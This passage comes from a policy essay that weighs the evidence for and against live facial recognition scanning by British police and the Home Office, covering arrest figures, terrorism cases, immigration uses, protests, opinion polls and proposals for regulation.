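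This is a good argument for scanning for people like him, but not for everyone on the list. Theft was the most common offence among the arrests Wilding examined, and more than half of London's alerts in the year to September 2025 led to no arrest. Mahmood's claim that the technology has taken "thousands of dangerous criminals" off the streets also covers every kind of facial recognition, including searches of old CCTV footage, which don't involve scanning crowds.

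Supporters can also say that scanning relies less on officers' hunches. About one in seven stop and searches in England and Wales leads to an arrest, compared with 46 per cent of face scanning alerts in London. People are also poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* (Ritchie and Gray) cites error rates of up to 32.5 and 34 per cent on two standard tests.

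The comparison with stop and search supports face scanning less than it seems to, because the two find different things. An officer who searches someone is usually looking for drugs or a knife, which a face camera can't detect. Scanning would not automatically reduce stops based on hunches, though forces could check their own records to see whether it had. Officers still choose who goes on the watchlist, where the cameras go and how to treat the person flagged, as Shaun Thompson's half-hour stop showed.

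Finding missing people is probably the most popular use of face scanning. In the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), 91 per cent of adults thought it at least sometimes acceptable to scan for vulnerable people. But the government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, gives the example of a missing 15-year-old whom officers had already stopped and then identified with a phone app, so they did not need to scan a crowd to find him. A live scan could find a child whom officers had not noticed, but British Transport Police left missing people off its list when its railway pilot began, so the pilot could not show how often this happens.

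Some missing people don't want to be found. An adult may have left home to escape a violent partner, and a child may have run away from a carer. An alert can still help if officers check privately that the person is safe, but they need to respond differently than they would to a suspect.

### The case against scanning

Big Brother Watch argues that people in Britain shouldn't have to identify themselves to police unless officers suspect them of something. It says live scanning reverses this by checking everyone, and calls the scans "mass identity checks".

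The cameras check the faces of people whom nobody suspects of anything, though the police never identify most of them. Airport baggage checks also search people who are not under suspicion, but they look for weapons that could kill everybody on the aircraft, so each passenger benefits from the search of the others. Scanning a station for a gunman would have a similar justification. It is much harder to argue that thousands of commuters benefit enough from a check on one man's bail conditions to justify scanning them all.

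Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) makes the related point that a tool can be useful without being necessary. Mahmood's comparison with DNA supports this. Police could solve more crimes if they had everyone's DNA on file, but in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA of people who had not been convicted. The comparison isn't perfect, since police delete unmatched face templates immediately, whereas they had kept the DNA.

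Big Brother Watch also fears that people will lose their anonymity in public. Number plate scanning shows how this could happen. Police cameras check the plates of passing cars against a list, and police can keep the records for a year. In December 2025, according to Liberty, reporters found that police were using artificial intelligence to search those records for "suspicious" journeys, so the system was no longer used only to find listed cars.

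Some harms of face scanning would grow if the software made fewer mistakes, which are often campaigners' main concern. Better software lets police use longer lists without stopping many more innocent people. London's false alert rate in 2024–25 was about 1 in 300,000, with lists of roughly 17,000 pictures. At the same threshold, police could search for about five million people before they reached the College of Policing's limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces, so only policy now restricts the size of the list, as accuracy once did.

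Greater accuracy is a real gain because it reduces wrongful stops, and police could use it to run short watchlists with almost no errors. But police can't answer an objection to searching everyone by showing that they rarely stop the wrong person.

### Could live scanning stop a terrorist attack?

Neil Basu, a former head of Britain's counter-terrorism policing, endorsed live facial recognition in the Home Office announcement. He predicted that it would catch many more criminals but did not name an attack it had stopped. The lack of a public example doesn't prove that it has never stopped one, since a foiled attack might stay secret, but police publicise much smaller successes, and a foiled attack would be their best argument for the technology.

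A watchlist can only find attackers whom the authorities already know, but many attackers are known to them. In four of the five terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, officials had come across at least one attacker beforehand. MI5, the domestic security service, had once investigated Khalid Masood, who attacked Westminster Bridge, and Salman Abedi, who bombed the Manchester Arena. It was still investigating Khuram Butt, who led the London Bridge attack. Officials had referred the Parsons Green bomber, Ahmed Hassan, to a programme that tries to steer people away from extremism. In the fifth attack, Darren Osborne, who was unknown to the authorities, drove a van into worshippers in Finsbury Park.

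But police can know about someone without having a reason to stop him. In 2017 MI5 was investigating about 3,000 people and had previously investigated another 20,000. Suppose police put all 23,000 on a watchlist, and these people used stations as often as everyone else. About 34 of them would pass through a station with 100,000 passengers a day, and a system with a 79 per cent hit rate would correctly identify about 27. Almost all of those 27 would be catching a train. Police would have no grounds to arrest them, and could not follow 27 people a day from every large station.

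A camera might have helped most in Abedi's attack. He reached Manchester's Victoria station, next to the arena, about two hours before he set off his bomb. An alert could have brought officers to him in time if he was on the watchlist, the camera captured his face under his baseball cap and the officers decided to stop him. But MI5 had closed its investigation of him and he had no terrorism conviction, so he would not have qualified for the watchlist under the terrorism category that British Transport Police use today.

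Two later attackers would have qualified for a watchlist, but police would have learned nothing new from an alert. The authorities already knew where both men were supposed to be, but did not know what they were about to do. Usman Khan, who killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall in London in 2019, had travelled to Euston that morning with official permission. Armed officers were already following Sudesh Amman when he stabbed two people in Streatham in 2020.

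Live scanning is more promising when police are searching for a particular suspect. Hassan left his bomb on a train in September 2017, and police caught him at the port of Dover the next day. In such a search, cameras at ports and stations could look for one face for a few days, and officers would know what to do if they found it. This is a reason to have the technology available in an emergency, but not to scan commuters every week to look for thousands of other people.

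### From deportation orders to overstayed visas

Critics warn that police and governments will keep finding new uses for the cameras. The Home Office's immigration scanning is a good test of this prediction, because the department's written policies show who it intended to look for at each stage.

| Date | Whom the Home Office may look for | Where |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | People under deportation orders | Holyhead port |
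| February 2026 | The same group, plus people wanted on warrants for immigration crimes | Specified ports |
| October 2026 | People subject to administrative immigration enforcement, reportedly including visa overstayers | Reportedly also transport hubs and major events |

Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports* describes the first list, and the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* sets out the second stage. McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that the October policy added safeguards for watchlists and accuracy thresholds. But The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the policy also covers administrative enforcement. This usually means removing people from the country without prosecuting them. EconoTimes'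 *UK Expands Facial Recognition Use in Immigration Enforcement* (2026) mentions visa overstayers, and IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that in November the department was still considering scanning at transport hubs and public events.

Passengers arriving at Holyhead from Ireland don't face routine passport checks, and the Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* cites intelligence that some people use such routes to avoid scrutiny. Scanning faces at the port therefore adds a check that passport officers don't routinely carry out. This argument doesn't apply at a London terminus or a concert, where few people have just crossed a border.

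The government can reasonably argue that immigration rules mean little if nobody enforces them. But an overstayed visa has no victim comparable to the victim of a rape or a robbery, and thousands of people are scanned in either case. Immigration scanning could also make the cameras look more productive, because a city crowd may include many overstayers. A rise in arrests would then be weak evidence that the public was safer.

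Wrong records are a particular danger. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that they could cause the system to flag people who have a right to be in the country. EconoTimes reports that officers will check alerts before acting, but comparing two photographs of a traveller won't reveal that her visa record is out of date. In Buenos Aires, Guillermo Ibarrola spent six days in custody because of a wrong record, even though the software had recognised him correctly.

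The Home Office has kept at least one useful limit. Under its earlier policy, officers could not take enforcement action against someone just for avoiding the scanned area, according to Biometric Update. But someone whose immigration status is unsettled might still stay away from a station or an event, even if they need to travel or want to report a crime there.

Harkness (2026) points out in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* that on 4 November, the day the government announced tougher safeguards for police, the Guardian and Liberty reported on its immigration plans. In under a year, the department had twice widened the group it could look for. It published the policies, so people could object, but Parliament did not have to approve either change. According to Liberty, Transport for London was also considering face recognition against fare evasion in 2025. Although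 that use was only under consideration, these examples provide some evidence for the critics' warning about new uses.

### The first scan at a London protest

The Metropolitan Police did not use live facial recognition at the Unite the Kingdom rally, led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, in September 2025, although they had used it at Notting Hill Carnival weeks earlier. Officers made 24 arrests at the rally. Rowley denied that the force had double standards and said it had not used the technology at any London protest, according to Jaffer in *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*.

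Eight months later the force scanned people on their way to the next Unite the Kingdom march. It deployed about 4,000 officers that day for two large demonstrations and the FA Cup final, and warned of risks from extremism and hate crime, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026). It used the cameras to look for suspects, including people still wanted after violence at the 2025 rally, according to Particle.news' *London Police Use Live Facial Recognition*.

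That is a better reason than police usually have for choosing a place, because someone who fought at one march may well come to the next. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that police can already detain anyone who is violent at a protest. They can, but that doesn't help them find someone who was violent last year.

The scan led to three arrests, or one per 4,400 faces, a slightly worse rate than the London average for the year. The force had reported 43 arrests across the day's events by the evening, so the cameras accounted for a small part of the police work. The result doesn't show whether the three people had taken part in the earlier violence, which was the reason for scanning a protest.

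A list limited to suspects from the earlier rally would be much easier to defend than the usual citywide one. With a citywide list, a person with an unpaid fine or an old theft charge might have to choose between attending a lawful march and avoiding arrest. Police should have to show why they must look for such people at a protest rather than on an ordinary street.

### Does scanning keep people away?

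Hurfurt said that scanning at protests would put many people off expressing their views. Privacy International (2026) argued only that people who know they are under surveillance may avoid a protest. Silkie Carlo told the High Court that she had stayed away from a protest for this reason. Her account shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

The Home Office survey provides a rough measure. In January 2025, researchers asked 3,920 adults in England and Wales whether it would affect their decision to enter a public area if police were using live facial recognition there.

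| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It would make no difference | 67% |
| Might avoid the area or spend less time there | 17% |
| Would avoid it completely | 4% |
| Would be more willing to enter | 8% |
| Not sure | 5% |

About one person in five might change their plans, though only one in 25 was certain to stay away. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would or might avoid the area. Young adults and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were also more likely to consider avoiding it or cutting their visit short. An average can hide a large effect on a small group, which matters for protests because many concern minorities.

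These answers are still weak evidence about protests. The question concerned an unspecified public area, so some people may have imagined a shopping street they could easily avoid. People who care deeply about a cause may attend a protest despite the scanning, while those who fear the police may be more reluctant to protest than to go shopping. People also often act differently from how they say they would in surveys.

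The best evidence of an effect on behaviour comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Governments bought more of it after unrest, and where they had bought it, weather that usually favours protests was followed by fewer protests. This suggests that facial recognition can suppress protest where the state punishes protesters. It doesn't show that a facial recognition van would have the same effect in Britain, where protest marches are legal.

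Researchers could learn much more by surveying supporters of a cause before and after police announce a scan, and asking afterwards who went. Comparing similar marches with and without face scanning would also help. Until someone does this, the claim that scanning deters many British protesters is plausible but unproven. The police can't treat a large turnout as evidence against the claim, because nobody counts the people who stayed at home.

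### What do the polls measure?

Surveys find high support for police face recognition and high concern about it, often among the same people. The figures depend heavily on whether the question mentions a crowd, a serious crime or a possible mistake.

| Survey | What people were responding to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and Gray, January 2026 | Police using the technology to search for people on watchlists | Almost 80% comfortable |
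| Ritchie and Gray, January 2026 | Trust in police to use it responsibly | About 55% |
| Home Office, January 2025 | Use of facial recognition in policing generally | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| Home Office, January 2025 | A police van scanning passers-by for suspects | 59% always or usually acceptable, 29% sometimes, 8% never |
| Opinium, London, 2026 | Some police use of the technology | 70% support |
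| Opinium, London, 2026 | Errors leading to arrests of innocent people | About two-thirds worried |

The figure of almost 80 per cent comes from a question about watchlists that doesn't mention that police scan everyone else to find the people on them. Ritchie and Gray got almost the same result in 2020, but trust in the police to use the technology responsibly has since fallen from 63 to about 55 per cent. The two samples covered slightly different areas, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In 2026, only about a tenth of people felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when police use the technology.

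The Home Office question about a van explains live scanning better, but it refers to the flagged person as a suspect. It doesn't mention people on bail whom officers only want to check on, or someone like Thompson who isn't on the list. The department can also report the result as 88 per cent acceptance by including people who said "sometimes". Someone who would allow a scan for a murderer but not for a shoplifter would answer "sometimes", but could oppose much of what London's police do now.

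Acceptance also depends on where the scanning happens. In the same survey, 81 per cent thought live scanning acceptable at airports, 70 per cent at train and bus stations and 64 per cent at protests, but only 37 per cent on residential streets. Only 23 per cent chose feeling personally safer as a benefit of police face recognition. People seem to accept the cameras mainly because they expect them to help catch criminals, rather than because they feel safer.

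The company that commissioned the London poll sells what it calls "privacy-first" face verification, so it had an interest in publicising people's worries. According to Jaffer, 72 per cent of Londoners wanted the public to have a say, and half saw a risk of racial bias. In the Home Office survey, only 20 per cent selected bias from a list of concerns. London's population is different, and people also tend to select fewer worries from a long list than they report when asked about each one.

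In the London poll, 70 per cent backed some police use of face scanning, but more than half wanted it used only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. The results don't support unrestricted scanning, or the conclusion Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch drew from them, that the "vast majority" oppose being treated like guinea pigs.

A clear majority in favour would not settle whether scanning is fair. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent of people who trust the police completely supported face recognition, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't trust them at all. Someone who expects officers to treat them well gives up little by supporting the cameras. The people most harmed by mistakes may be a small part of any national sample.

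### Ban, pause, restrict or expand?

British campaigners, regulators and ministers broadly agree that there should be a specific law, but they disagree about what it should let police do and whether scanning should continue in the meantime.

| Position | Who supports it | When police could scan a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Big Brother Watch | Never, or at least only within limits like the EU's |
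| Pause | Big Brother Watch, and a Commons committee in 2019 | Not until there is a law |
| Serious needs only | Liberty | For a short list of purposes, with independent approval |
| Broad use with oversight | The government | When use is proportionate and wanted people could be present |

Big Brother Watch appears twice because it wants a ban but would also accept smaller steps. In June 2026 it urged the Metropolitan Police to stop until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Webster's position in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) is close to Liberty's. He would prohibit anything the law doesn't expressly allow and require an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance.

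*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use of face scanning with effective safeguards. Gikay (2026) proposes a compromise in which police would continue to authorise ordinary scans themselves but need independent approval for those that call for closer scrutiny. A scan at a protest would be an obvious candidate for independent approval.

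The choice between a ban and a strict law depends mostly on values. If searching innocent people without suspicion is always wrong, no number of arrests can justify it. Few people seem to hold that view firmly. In the Home Office survey, 306 people said that scanning for suspects was never acceptable. When asked about particular offences, 54 per cent of them accepted it for murder, and only 30 per cent still rejected it for every offence.

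Whether to pause face scanning depends more on facts. London's cameras led to about 160 arrests a month in 2026, so a year's pause could mean up to 1,900 fewer arrests, minus those that officers would have made anyway. But each new van and fixed camera makes it harder for Parliament to choose a restrictive law. Liberty complained that in its consultation the government assumed growing use and never asked whether police should use the technology at all.

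The dispute between Liberty and the government would be easier to settle if police published the offence behind every alert and what happened in court. If most of the valuable arrests were for rape, serious violence and similar crimes, police could accept Liberty's limits and lose little. If many dangerous people would have gone free under a strict list of offences, the government would have a much better case for broader powers. London's deployment record leaves out the offences, so neither side can use it to show which is true.
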